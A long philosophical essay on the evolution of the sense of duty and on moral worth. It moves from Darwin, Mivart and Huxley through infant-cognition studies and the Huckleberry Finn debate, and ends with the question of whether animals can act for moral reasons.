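In *The Descent of Man* (1871; second edition 1874), Darwin tried to explain how a sense of duty could grow out of innate dispositions. He agreed with writers who considered the moral sense by far the most important difference between humans and other animals. He quoted Kant's question about where duty comes from and remarked that, as far as he knew, nobody had approached it purely through natural history. He proposed that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as well developed as a human's.

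In Darwin's account, the social instincts come first, leading animals to enjoy one another's company, feel some sympathy and help, though only within their own group. He thought that some kinds of help, such as posting sentinels, depend on a special instinct. He attributed others to sympathy, arguing that they are too rare for a special instinct to have developed. For example, a traveller had found a very fat but completely blind pelican on a salt lake in Utah and inferred that other pelicans had been feeding it. Darwin also considered the theory that we relieve other people's suffering to relieve the painful memories it revives in us. He objected that we sympathise far more with people we love than with people we don't care about, although seeing either suffer should revive the same memories. This objection is reasonable but not decisive, because a loved one's pain may also be more unpleasant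 to watch.

In the next step, an animal that can recall its past acts will remember times when a brief desire overcame a social instinct. Hunger disappears after a meal and is then hard to imagine vividly, but the wish for companionship is always there. When the animal looks back, the lasting instinct is still unsatisfied, and this makes it unhappy. Darwin's example was the swallow, which sometimes migrates in late autumn and leaves its chicks to die in the nest. While the mother is feeding them, he supposed, her maternal instinct is probably stronger than her urge to migrate. But the urge persists all day, and at some moment when the chicks are out of sight, she leaves. The urge is gone by the end of the journey. Darwin thought she would feel an agony of remorse if she then could not stop picturing her chicks dying of cold and hunger.

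Language then allows a community to express what it expects of its members, and sympathy makes them care about its praise and blame. Finally, habit strengthens both the social instincts and obedience to the community, until a hungry man no longer thinks of stealing food. Darwin expected virtuous habits to grow stronger in later generations, but he did not share Spencer's prediction that the sense of duty would disappear. He concluded that the word "ought" seems merely to express awareness of a rule of conduct, "however it may have originated", and noted that we even say a pointer dog ought to point.

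Darwin's account explains how a conscience that grew out of feeling can oppose feeling. A person who acts on a passing instinct later regrets it because a more lasting instinct, reinforced by the community's opinion, remains. But lasting regret is not the same as believing that one has done wrong. Someone who wastes his savings on a single evening may regret it for years without thinking it immoral. Knowing that a rule exists isn't enough for a sense of duty either. Darwin mentioned men who felt agonies of shame because fear had made them refuse a duel, but a man could know the same code of honour and think it stupid. To have a sense of duty, he must think that he ought to follow the code.

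An instinct also does not deserve obedience just because it lasts. Darwin admitted in a footnote that hatred seems to be as persistent as any feeling, and that an early conscience would probably have reproached a man for failing to take revenge. He retold a magistrate's story about an Aboriginal man in Western Australia who, after his wife died of disease, believed he had a duty to kill a woman from a distant tribe. The magistrate threatened him with prison, and for months the man could not eat or rest. He eventually disappeared, and when he came back healthy, his other wife said he had killed a woman. If the story is true, his sense of duty was genuine, but he still killed an innocent person. Darwin's theory helps explain morality in the descriptive sense, but it does not show which rules are right.

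Darwin accepted that such a conscience could demand very different things. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The writer Frances Power Cobbe thought that general acceptance of such a theory would destroy human virtue. Darwin replied that he hoped few people's belief in virtue was so weakly supported. Sidgwick remarked that a superior bee would surely look for a milder solution to overpopulation. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had resorted to killing infants. But Sidgwick's remark raises a difficulty for him. A bee that wondered whether there was a milder way would be questioning its instincts and its community's views, so these would no longer fully determine what it took its duty to be.

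### Rescues without reflection

Darwin defined a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them. He saw no reason to think that other animals can do this, so he said that we do not call a Newfoundland dog's conduct moral when it pulls a child out of the water. Christine Korsgaard has more recently made a similar distinction based on self-government. But Darwin also described people who plunge into a torrent to save a stranger without a moment's reflection. He thought they acted from the same instinct as a little monkey at the Zoological Gardens that saved its keeper by attacking a fierce baboon. If the human and the monkey have the same motive, it is not obvious why only the human's act should be moral.

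Some writers avoided this problem by calling an act moral only if the agent had deliberated or overcome a temptation. Darwin answered that animals also hesitate between saving their young and saving themselves, and nobody calls them moral for it. He added that an act repeated often enough becomes automatic but is still moral. He thought people consider a good act most noble when it comes without effort, though he granted that someone who must first overcome fear deserves more credit in one way. He concluded that, since we cannot distinguish between motives, we count all acts of a certain class as moral if a moral being performs them.

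That conclusion is too generous, because Darwin's rule would make the reward-seeker's rescue as moral as anyone else's. The difference between two motives may matter even if they are hard to tell apart. Darwin's definition of a moral being suggests a better argument. A man who acts on impulse can think about it afterwards. He may be glad that he plunged in to save someone, and if he knocked over a child on the way, he can resolve to be more careful. His impulses belong to a character that he can partly correct, which is a good reason to hold him answerable for them. But this does not show that his impulse to save someone differed from the dog's, so it does not settle how much credit he deserves for the rescue.

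St George Mivart, a Catholic biologist, accused Darwin of overlooking an elementary distinction between material and formal morality. An act is materially moral if it is the right thing to do, whatever the motive. It is formally moral if the agent also does it with the conscious aim of fulfilling a duty. The acts of all four rescuers at the canal are materially moral, but only the dutiful rescuer's is also formally moral. Mivart treated it as an axiom that acts without this conscious aim are "absolutely destitute of the most incipient degree of real or formal goodness".

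In *Mr. Darwin's Critics* (1871), Huxley utterly rejected Mivart's axiom. He wrote that it implied a man who risks his life to save someone from drowning does nothing really good unless he tells himself, while taking off his coat, that he is doing it only because it is his duty. It also implied that someone who helps his neighbours purely because he loves them has no real goodness, which Huxley found hard to reconcile with the commandment to love one's neighbour. He thought people would become "a set of most unendurable prigs" if they ever adopted the axiom.

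The joke about the coat is a little unfair, because a man may have a settled intention to do his duty even while he is thinking only about undoing his buttons. On a more careful version of Mivart's view, that intention could count as part of his motive. The point about love is harder to answer, because the loving neighbour need not have any such intention.

Huxley also compared good people who never think about their own goodness to a calculating boy, a child who can do difficult sums without knowing how he does them. Nobody would refuse to call him an arithmetician. His answers come from an ability of his own, because he can do sums he has never seen before, which he couldn't do if he had only memorised a list of answers. Calling him an arithmetician is therefore consistent with Aristotle's claim that someone who merely produces a correct sentence is not a grammarian. The sympathetic rescuer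 can likewise find a new way to save a child, so the comparison supports calling the rescuer moral more strongly than it supports calling a jackdaw moral when it attacks a black cloth.

Huxley inferred that animals can perform good acts too. If acts done only from affection deserve moral approval, he asked, how could anyone who has owned a dog deny that dogs are capable of them? Darwin later wrote that he was glad Huxley shared his view of the distinction between material and formal morality. They agreed that a person can act morally without thinking of duty, but they disagreed about dogs. Huxley was willing to approve of a dog's affection, while Darwin would not call the dog's conduct moral because he had no reason to think it could approve or disapprove of its own motives.

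### Rules, temptation and shared hunts

Present-day theories often begin with social feelings, as Darwin did, and then try to explain in more detail how animals with such feelings came to think in terms of "ought". In a chapter of Stent's *Morality as a Biological Phenomenon* (1980), the psychologist Norbert Bischof suggested that human instincts have lost their power to compel and now act as emotional appeals. He connected this with the ability to imagine future needs. A man who is not hungry can store food for the winter, so he can choose between what he wants now and what he will want later. Bischof also gave a warning, still fair today, that theories in this area could not meet the usual standards of scientific proof.

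In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that our ancestors cared about one another enough to live together, but not enough to do so easily. They often failed to help or share, and then spent a lot of time making peace. They got along better once they developed normative guidance, the ability to understand a rule and act on it even when one feels like doing something else. Kitcher thinks that people may at first have obeyed rules because they feared punishment, and that other emotions later partly replaced this fear as a motive. On his account, people invented the rules to make up for the limits of their sympathy.

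If fear came first, the earliest rule-followers may not have had a sense of duty. Bischof mentioned dogs and chimpanzees that seem afraid to break a rule their owner has taught them, even when the owner encourages them to. A dog that won't get on the sofa when its owner calls it there has learned the rule thoroughly, but it may only expect something bad to happen. A person with a sense of duty can feel the same fear, but she also thinks there is a reason to obey and that other people ought to obey too.

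The philosopher Richard Joyce thinks moral judgement itself is probably an adaptation. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), he argues that a creature could want to help others without judging that it must. He suggests that natural selection favoured such judgements because they strengthen people's resolve. A woman who is merely fond of her neighbour may talk herself out of helping when she is tired. If she thinks it would be wrong not to help, she is less likely to do so, and others have more reason to trust her. If Joyce is right, part of the sense of duty is innate, and it evolved because sympathy and self-interest were not dependable enough.

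In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), the psychologist Michael Tomasello proposes that the sense of duty grew out of cooperation between partners. He thinks early humans came to depend on hunting and gathering food together, perhaps 400,000 years ago. Two people who hunt together have a joint goal, and each has a part that either could play. They therefore come to share standards for how each part should be done. If one wanders off halfway through, the other can protest on behalf of both, and the one who left can see that the protest is justified. Tomasello believes that such joint commitments gave rise to the feeling of owing something to a partner, and that larger groups later extended this feeling to everyone who shared their culture.

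Young children show some sign of a sense of duty. In *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments*, Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues (2009) had an adult play with three- and four-year-olds and then tempted the children away. Children who had agreed to play together were more likely than those who had made no agreement to acknowledge that they were leaving, for example by looking at the adult or handing over a toy. This suggests that they understood they had made a commitment. But even the youngest had already had three years to learn manners, so the experiment cannot show how much of that understanding is innate.

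### Infants, helpers and hinderers

Younger infants have had less time to learn. In *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. Sometimes a "helper" shape pushed the climber up from behind, and sometimes a "hinderer" pushed it back down. The experimenters then offered the babies both shapes to see which they would reach for. Fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds and all twelve six-month-olds chose the helper. When the experimenters replaced the climber with an object that had no eyes and did not move by itself, babies showed no significant preference between the shapes that pushed it.

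Many people took this as evidence that a moral sense is partly innate. But Scarf and colleagues (2012) noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top, so the babies might simply have liked the shape they associated with bouncing. When they made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer had pushed it down, babies tended to choose the hinderer.

Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2024), including Hamlin, repeated the hill experiment on a much larger scale in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants, and the analysis included 567, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. When the climber behaved like a living thing, 49.34 percent chose the helper, and when it was a lifeless object, 55.85 percent chose the shape that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance or from the other. Lucca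 and colleagues concluded that this was evidence against a preference for helpers in the hill experiment, and that the effect is weaker than earlier estimates, does not exist, or develops later.

The new result greatly weakens the original finding, which came from only 28 babies. It covers only one kind of scene and one age range, so infants could still prefer helpers in other conditions. It is also only weak evidence against Darwin, who thought that conscience needs memory, language and habit as well as social feelings, and so had no reason to expect one in a six-month-old. Even a reliable preference for helpers would be much less than a sense of duty. A baby who reaches for the helper may like it, or expect it to be pleasant company, without judging that it did right or that the baby ought to do the same.

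### Where a motive comes from

If Joyce is right that natural selection gave people a tendency to judge that they must help others, then evolution would explain both the dutiful rescuer's conscience and the reflex rescuer's plunge into the canal. The dutiful rescuer would still have jumped in because he thought he ought to save the child, not by reflex. A sense of duty with an innate origin is still a sense of duty, and it differs from an innate adjustment in what moves the agent at the time.

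Mivart overlooked this when he complained that, on Darwin's view, virtue is "a mere kind of retrieving". Huxley asked what would be wrong with that. He pointed out that sculpture is a way of cutting stone and music is a way of making noise, but these descriptions leave out what makes each valuable. He added that people inherit many of their moral tendencies from their ancestors whether or not evolution is true, which does not make them any less kind.

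Biologists and psychologists make a related distinction about altruism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, behaviour is biologically altruistic if it helps another animal reproduce at a possible cost to the helper, and psychologically altruistic if it is motivated by concern for the other. A father who nurses his sick daughter because he loves her is not a biological altruist, since he is helping his own genes survive, but he is not thinking about his genes. Natural selection may explain why fathers love their daughters, but that does not make reproduction his real motive.

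The origin of a belief can also give someone a reason to doubt it. Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers that he has taken it should doubt his belief until he finds independent evidence. Joyce argues that evolution may similarly have given people their moral beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. Other philosophers reply that people can examine and correct their moral beliefs, as Sidgwick's superior bee might have done. Even if Joyce's argument succeeds, it only gives the dutiful rescuer a reason to doubt that he had a duty, and does not show that something other than his belief in that duty made him jump.

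A person can act from duty whether her sense of duty is learned or innate. Suppose one woman's parents taught her that she ought to help strangers, while another was born with a tendency to think so. If each pulls a child out of a canal because she believes she ought to, both act from duty. A third woman may have inherited the same tendency and yet jump in only because the child's face frightens her. To tell her motive from theirs, it would be more useful to know what she would have done if she had felt nothing for the child than where her conscience came from.

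## Can a person act for the right reasons without thinking the act right?

The woman who jumps into the canal because the child's face frightens her may have no opinion about whether she ought to. Huckleberry Finn, the boy who narrates Mark Twain's 1884 novel, thinks he is doing wrong when he protects a friend who is escaping from slavery, and he feels ashamed of it. Philosophers have argued about him since Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), which treats the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality.

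### Huck and the slave-catchers

Huck is running away from a violent father, and Jim from Miss Watson, the woman who owns him. They travel down the Mississippi together on a raft. When Jim starts talking about being nearly free, Huck's conscience torments him. Everyone he knows thinks helping a slave escape is stealing, and he asks himself what poor Miss Watson ever did to him to deserve such treatment. He decides to turn Jim in and sets off for the shore in a canoe.

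On the way, two armed men hunting for runaways ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth, but he can't. He says the man is white, and when they want to see for themselves, he lets them think his father is on board with smallpox, so they keep their distance. Afterwards he feels miserable because he believes he has done wrong. Then he realises that he would feel just as miserable if he had given Jim up, and he decides not to bother about right and wrong any more.

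Huck did what was right, but not from duty, since he thought his duty was to betray Jim. Philosophers disagree about whether he deserves credit. On the right-reasons view, a right act has moral worth if the agent does it because of the features that make it right, such as the fact that it saves a man from slavery. Huck's act may well meet this condition. On the rightness view, the agent must do the act because it is right, and Huck did not. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe these as the two positions that have dominated the debate.

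### Responding to what makes an act right

Nomy Arpaly's *Moral Worth* gives the best-known defence of Huck. Arpaly agrees with Kant that the shopkeeper who charges fair prices for profit does right only by accident. She thinks it is an accident because what attracts him to fair prices has nothing to do with what makes them right. The unreliability of the profit motive doesn't explain it, since he would deserve no credit even in a world where an invisible hand made profit-seekers always act rightly. Arpaly compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel, for reasons unrelated to what makes it good. She concludes that people deserve praise for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right.

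A person can want to do right and still not act for the right reasons. Arpaly imagines Ron, a Jewish extremist who believes that killing people is not wrong in general but that killing Jews is. He would very much like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. Ron is correct that killing her would be wrong, but he thinks so only because she is Jewish, so he seems to have done the right thing by luck.

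Arpaly uses Huck to argue that wanting to do right is not necessary either. On her reading, Huck spends his days on the raft with Jim, who shares his language, ignorance and superstitions, and without ever thinking about it, Huck keeps noticing that Jim is a person like himself. At one point he surprises himself by apologising to Jim, which was unthinkable in a society that treated black people as less than human. When he gets the chance to betray Jim, Huck holds back largely because he has come to see him as a person. Jim's being a person is also what makes betraying him wrong, so Huck acts for the right reasons without knowing that they are the right reasons.

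Huck is the reverse of a familiar kind of person, one who has liberal opinions but crosses the road when they see someone of another race. Arpaly also describes a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, then loses sleep helping his classmates. Most people would regard him as a kind person who is bad at theory.

Arpaly adds that an agent deserves more credit the deeper the concern behind the act. She says that Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, often felt pangs of compassion for the regime's victims and regarded this compassion as weakness. If he had been too tired one evening to suppress the feeling and had let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany, he would have acted against his convictions and, we may suppose, for the same reasons as Huck. Arpaly thinks he would deserve hardly any credit, because his compassion prevailed only when he was exhausted,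 whereas Huck's concern for Jim overcomes his convictions when he is wide awake.

How long a concern lasts is only evidence of how deep it is. A teacher who has not missed a class in twenty-six years probably cares about his students. But if he would be just as punctual managing child workers in an unsafe fireworks factory, he deserves little credit for his record. Arpaly therefore separates moral credit from dependability, which Aristotle had combined with it by requiring a firm character.

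Her defence of Huck depends on why he lied to the men, and she admits that other reconstructions are possible. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, quotes Twain's notice at the front of the novel, which threatens to prosecute anyone who tries to find a motive in it, and asks whether philosophers have been finding the right motives. As Huck paddles away, Jim calls him the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him, so Huck may have lied because of the promise, or because he couldn't face Jim's disappointment.

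At Stockholm University's *Higher seminar in Practical Philosophy*, Lorentzon (2024) proposed that Huck is right to believe that people should be loyal to their friends, but wrong to think that Miss Watson's property rights matter more. If his belief in loyalty helped stop him from turning Jim in, he was not acting entirely without moral thought, and he is a less perfect example of someone who acts well without thinking the act right than philosophers often assume.

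In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) defends a similar but more exact view, that an act has moral worth if and only if the agent's reasons for doing it coincide with the reasons that morally justify it. The child's danger justifies a rescue and is also the sympathetic rescuer's reason for jumping in. The reward-seeker's reason is the money, which does not justify the rescue. Unlike Arpaly, Markovits gives no weight to the agent's general dispositions. She imagines a fanatical dog-lover who saves a drowning stranger but would have abandoned the stranger if his dog had needed saving too. She thinks the rescue still has moral worth, as long as he acted for the right reasons at the time.

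Who gets credit then depends partly on which moral theory is true. Utilitarians hold that an act is right because it produces the most happiness overall. If so, a woman who thinks only about one child's danger does not save him for quite the right reason, and her rescue would seem to lack moral worth. Markovits counts such implications against utilitarianism, but a utilitarian might count them against her formula instead, or say that the child's happiness is close enough to the right reason. Kantians face a similar question, since few people who keep a promise do so because they could not will everyone to break theirs.

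### Wanting what is right, under that description or another

Defenders of the right-reasons view often express it with a distinction from the philosophy of language. Suppose Clara wants the best bread in town, whichever it is, while Tom wants the rye loaf from the corner bakery, which happens to be the best. Clara wants the best bread *de dicto*, meaning under that description. Tom wants it *de re*, meaning he wants the thing that fits the description, whether or not he thinks of it that way. If they read that another bakery now makes the best bread, Clara will change bakeries and Tom will not.

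A person can want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, or want something that in fact makes acts right, such as a friend's safety. These desires can lead her to act differently if she decides that helping her friend would be wrong. She will stop helping if all she wanted was to do right, but she may carry on, as Huck did, if she wanted her friend to be safe.

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that good people are not basically motivated by the *de dicto* desire to do what is right. He observed that they change what they want when they change their moral views. A voter who becomes convinced that another party's policies are more just, for example, will usually come to want that party to win. One explanation is that she wanted all along to do what was right and has corrected her idea of what that is. Smith thought this explanation made her sound worse than she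 is, because she would care about justice only as a way of doing right. He thought good people care directly about justice, honesty and the welfare of those they love. Johnson King (2018), in *Trying to Act Rightly*, quotes his view that common sense considers the *de dicto* motive "a fetish or moral vice".

Smith connected this with an example from Bernard Williams, in which a man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife, Williams wrote, he has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough. Michael Stocker had given a similar example in 1976. You are bored and lonely in hospital, and a friend comes across town to visit you. You thank him warmly, but he insists that he came only because he thought it was his duty. As you gradually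 realise that he means it, the visit loses much of its value for you.

These examples are persuasive about friends and wives, who want to matter to someone as particular people, but less so about strangers. A patient might be happy to see a hospital volunteer who came because she believed somebody ought to visit lonely people. The examples also don't show anything wrong with a friend who visits out of affection and thinks he should. Stocker's visitor disappoints because he lacks affection, and he would still lack it if he stopped thinking of the visit as a duty.

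Johnson King argues that philosophers have compared the two motives unfairly. They tend to imagine one person who wants to do right but has appalling ideas about what is right, and another who wants to be fair and knows what fairness involves. But someone can also want to be fair and be mistaken about what fairness involves. A father who gives each child exactly the same amount of help with schoolwork may think this fair, although one of them cannot read. His mistake doesn't make wanting to be fair a bad motive, and the same is true of wanting to do right when someone is mistaken about what is right.

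She also questions why the features that directly make an act right should be special. An act may be right because it is fair, and fair because it gives resources to whoever needs them most. Someone who wants to act fairly then wants what is right *de re* but wants fairness *de dicto*. If aiming at rightness instead of what makes acts right is a fetish, then aiming at fairness instead of what makes acts fair should be one too.

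This seems a good reply to Smith. It is hard to see a vice in someone who faces an agonising decision and badly wants to do the right thing but doesn't know what that is. She cannot simply follow her concern for the features that make an act right, because she is trying to find out what they require. Still, on this reply, the wish to do right is one good motive among others, and Huck could deserve credit without it.

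### Knowing that the act is right

Defenders of the rightness view usually appeal to luck to argue that an act has no moral worth without a concern for rightness. Suppose a man tells a grieving mother, truthfully, that her son did not suffer. He says it to comfort her, and the comfort is part of what makes it right to say. But he would have said it even if it had been false. He acted for a good reason, yet it seems partly lucky that he did right, because honesty also mattered and he paid no attention to it.

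Sliwa (2016), in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, would rule out this kind of luck by requiring knowledge. On her account, an act has moral worth if and only if the agent's concern to do what is right and her knowledge that the act is right together motivate it. The comforter does not know that he is doing right if he hasn't considered whether his words are true. Ron does not know it either, since his belief about Tamara rests on a false principle. On Sliwa's account, people can also earn credit for acting on moral advice. A man whose trustworthy sister tells him he ought to apologise can apologise because he knows it is right, even if he can't see why. On the right-reasons view, he has not responded to what makes the apology right.

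Arpaly had anticipated a requirement of this kind. She granted that wanting to do right, together with moral knowledge, might be enough for moral worth, but offered Huck as proof that the combination isn't necessary. The requirement also looks too strict for people who are unsure. A nurse might think hard about whether to report a colleague, remain in doubt, and act correctly on her best guess. She doesn't know that she is doing right, but it would be harsh to deny her all credit.

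Johnson King sets a weaker condition than knowledge. In "Accidentally Doing the Right Thing", a chapter of *Trying to Act Rightly*, she argues from the nature of deliberate action that a person deserves praise for acting rightly only if she was trying to. She defines trying to act rightly as wanting to do the right thing for its own sake, working out what that is, and doing it because it is right. The uncertain nurse meets this condition, but Huck does not, because if he was trying to do right at all that day, he was trying to turn Jim in, which he failed to do.

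Suppose a woman deliberately visits a museum and turns out to be its millionth visitor. Nobody would praise her for achieving that. Huck likewise protected Jim deliberately, and protecting him was right, but on this view he did not deliberately do the right thing.

The two cases are not quite alike. The woman's reasons for visiting have nothing to do with her visit being the millionth, but Huck's act was right because it protected Jim, which was what he was trying to do. A closer comparison might be a man who lights a stove to warm his room. Warming the air speeds up its molecules. He may never have heard of molecules, and so not be trying to speed them up, but it is no coincidence that he does. "By accident" can mean either unintentionally or by a lucky coincidence. If Arpaly is right about Huck's motive, Huck did right by accident only in the first sense. Johnson King needs a further reason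 to think this deprives him of credit.

Johnson King need not think badly of Huck. Elsewhere in *Trying to Act Rightly*, she recommends judging people's motives, actions and beliefs separately and giving partial credit. Her book *Praiseworthiness* sets out the types of thing for which people can deserve praise and offers conditions for each. So she can admire Huck's concern for Jim and still deny that he deserves praise for doing what was right. Arpaly accepts that Huck would be a better person if his convictions were not appalling. They agree about much of what is good and bad in him, but disagree about whether his act has moral worth.

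### The same rescue in other circumstances

The charge of luck is easier to assess with a single case. Suppose the sympathetic rescuer at the canal jumps in only because the child is in danger, and the dutiful rescuer jumps in only because he believes he ought to. The table shows what each would probably do in different versions of the case. In every version, the right thing is to save as many children as possible.

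| What is different | The sympathetic rescuer | The dutiful rescuer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Jumps in | Jumps in |
| Both accept a code that requires them to let an outsider's child drown | Jumps in and feels guilty | Walks on |
| Both are numb with grief | May walk on | Jumps in |
| A stranger shouts that two more children are drowning round the bend, too far away for her or him to save all three | Probably stays with the child she can see | Runs to the two |

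A defender of the right-reasons view can argue that the dutiful rescuer did right only because he happened to grow up with decent beliefs. With Huck's education, he would have followed his code and left the child to drown. A defender of the rightness view can reply that the sympathetic rescuer did right only because grief had not numbed her sympathy and the child who most needed her was in front of her rather than out of sight.

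Sliwa can reply that the man who accepts the code lacks moral knowledge, so he is not the kind of agent she had in mind. Arpaly can reply that a woman with a deeper concern for children would be less easily numbed by grief, and would also care about the two she can't see. But both replies rely on a rescuer with more knowledge or more concern than the one described. A rescuer with enough of either would do right in every row of the table, but few actual people would.

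Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, argues that neither side can hold two appealing claims together: that an act with moral worth is never right by accident, and that its worth doesn't depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. The table suggests why. If the other rows matter, each rescuer fails in at least one of them. If they don't, neither side can use them to accuse the other of relying on luck, and we are left only with the fact that both rescuers acted for a reason somebody finds admirable. The charge of luck therefore gives little help in choosing between the views unless one of them can answer it without giving up something else.

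Some defenders of the right-reasons view have tried to exclude luck. Fearnley accepts that other circumstances matter and builds them into the conditions for moral worth. This helps, but supporters would have to give up the intuition behind Markovits's dog-lover, that one good rescue is enough. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, appeals instead to conditional reasons, which count in favour of an act only if some condition holds. For example, the child's danger may be a reason to jump in here provided that nobody else needs the rescuer more. Someone who responds to both the reason and its condition will run to the two children when she hears about them. She does not have to think about rightness, but she does have to be sensitive to more than the sight of one frightened child.

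### Between the two views

Nathan Howard is one of several philosophers who have looked for a compromise between the two sides. He starts from a problem with the simple formula that an agent's reasons should match the reasons that justify the act. The same fact can move people in different ways. That a child is drowning also moves someone who wants a reward, because without a drowning child there would be no reward. If reasons are just facts, he acts on the right one. Howard therefore treats a reason as a fact together with a goal. The reward-seeker and the sympathetic rescuer respond to the same fact, but his goal is money and hers is the child's safety, and only hers matches what justifies the rescue. This seems to improve on the simple formula, and it does not require anyone to think about duty.

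Keshav Singh requires somewhat more. He thinks that both main views fail to exclude acts that are right only by accident, and proposes that a right act has moral worth when sufficient moral reasons motivate the agent *as* moral reasons. She needn't have concluded that the act is right overall, but the child's danger must count for her as a moral reason. A thrill-seeker who likes danger would not meet this condition. Huck might meet it if he felt that Jim's trust made a claim on him, even one that he thought Miss Watson's claim outweighed, but not if he simply found that he couldn't say the words.

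Another possibility is that acting for the right reasons requires know-how instead of knowledge of what is right. People who speak a language well can form sentences they have never heard, though many couldn't state a rule of grammar. Similarly, someone may know how to treat a frightened friend, including when to be silent and when a comforting remark would be a lie, without being able to say why any of it is right. The man who comforted the grieving mother lacked this know-how, since he would have lied to her just as readily. This account fits Aristotle's comparison well, because the person who repeats a whispered Greek sentence doesn't know how to form one.

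*From duty for the right reasons* questions cognitivism, an assumption that makes the two views look like rivals. Cognitivists hold that moral beliefs are attempts to represent moral facts. If so, believing that an act is right is different from caring about the person it helps, and it makes sense to ask which of them moved the agent. The paper argues that the difficulty shrinks if we give up cognitivism. Thinking an act right might then consist partly in practical attitudes, such as favouring acts that relieve suffering, and a person moved by such an attitude could be acting both from duty and for the right reasons. Many philosophers will think this one problem is not reason enough to give up cognitivism. Huck would also still need explaining, because he fails to act on the views he would defend if asked.

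Arridge (2025) argues in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology* that a fully worthy act is both responsive to reasons and spontaneous. On this view, Anna's rescue, in which she never considers walking on, would be worthier than that of a dutiful rescuer who has to push himself into the water. The view would also explain why people can admire Huck more for his unplanned lie than for the hours of moral reflection before it, which nearly led him to betray his friend.

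### Could a reflex qualify?

Arpaly thinks the reflex rescuer earns no credit, even if Huck can earn it without any thought of right and wrong. In her view, if Huck had helped Jim because of some "purely atavistic mechanism", perhaps like the human tendency to favour animals with big eyes, he would not have been acting for reasons, and his act would have earned no praise.

Markovits's formula has the same result. It requires the agent's reasons to coincide with the reasons that justify the act, and someone who jumps into the water at the sound of a splash has no reasons for doing so. Saving captives might well justify an attack. But even if jackdaws evolved their attack because it saved captives, that justification would match only the reason the reaction evolved, not any bird's motive.

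The strength of the reflex does not help either. Arpaly says one sign of deep concern is that a person is hard to stop from acting, and the reflex rescuer might be very hard to stop. But she lists other signs, including what a person feels and notices, and he fails to notice a child stuck silently under a jetty. In connection with Aristotle, she discusses a soldier who defends his city steadfastly because he is drunk or abnormally fearless. The rescuer is more like this soldier, whose steadiness does not come from caring about the city.

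Arpaly may exclude too much, though. She says that Bennett sees Huck as merely squeamish and soft-hearted, unable to bear the sight of a man in chains, and that on this reading he does good only by accident. Whether it is an accident depends on what upsets him. His distress is close to a reflex if an actor in stage chains would upset him just as much, and if he would not mind Jim being sold as long as he did not see it. But if he would stop being upset on learning that the chains were a costume, and would be upset again at the news that Jim had been sold, then he is responding to what is happening to Jim. He would be acting for a right-making reason even if he had never noticed that Jim was his equal.

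A few philosophers would give a reflex more credit. Arpaly mentions that Julia Driver also considers Huck's act praiseworthy, but for reasons unrelated to his motives. If useful results can make a trait a virtue even without good motives, a reflex that saved enough children might count as one. This view has some appeal for deciding which traits to encourage, but it is hard to accept as an account of moral worth because it gives no obvious reason to credit the sympathetic rescuer more than the reward-seeker in a town where all the parents are rich.

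A more elaborate set of reflexes is harder for defenders of the right-reasons view to judge. Suppose the reflex rescuer reacted to silent bodies as well as splashes, did not jump in after logs, and had enough other reflexes to do what the sympathetic rescuer would do in every situation anyone had thought to try. If all these reactions depended on something in him that registered whether a child was in danger, it would be unreasonable to insist that he was still responding only to splashes and shapes. If they were just a long list of separate reactions, he would act as she does only until he met a situation the list did not cover.

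## Can animals act for moral reasons?

An elephant or a rat may register a companion's distress, as a rescuer may register a child's danger. The animal presumably has no beliefs about right and wrong, but it may not need them. Huckleberry Finn may have acted for the right reasons when he helped Jim escape slavery, even though he believed he was doing wrong. Many philosophers still deny that animals can act morally, however much they care about their companions, on the grounds that animals cannot examine their own motives. Shaftesbury accepted an early version of this requirement, and Christine Korsgaard is its most prominent recent defender.

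### Why caring might not be enough

Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, argues that scientists who look for the beginnings of morality in the altruism of apes pay too little attention to normative self-government, the capacity to do something because one thinks one ought to. This capacity is very close to a sense of duty. She thinks it concerns the form of a motive and not merely its content. Suppose two women want to comfort a grieving friend. One goes to him without asking herself whether she should. The other notices that she wants to go, asks herself whether she should, and goes because the answer is yes. They want the same thing, but only the second woman governs herself in Korsgaard's sense.

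In *Kantian Animal Moral Psychology*, Nelson quotes Korsgaard's remark that an animal's attitudes are "a lens through which she sees the world" and not part of the world she sees. A frightened antelope sees a lion as something to run from, but it does not see its own fear and wonder whether it is excessive. Korsgaard concludes that the antelope cannot make moral decisions because it cannot step back from its motives in this way.

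Nelson objects that this argument uses "rational" in two senses. Kant thought that people must regard themselves as free when they decide what to do, but must treat behaviour as the effect of earlier causes when they explain it, as scientists do. The rationality that makes morality possible is the kind people find in themselves when they decide, and no observation could prove that another being has or lacks it. Yet the claim that animals are not rational seems to rest on observations of what their minds can do. Nelson argues only that Kantians should treat the question of whether animals are moral as open.

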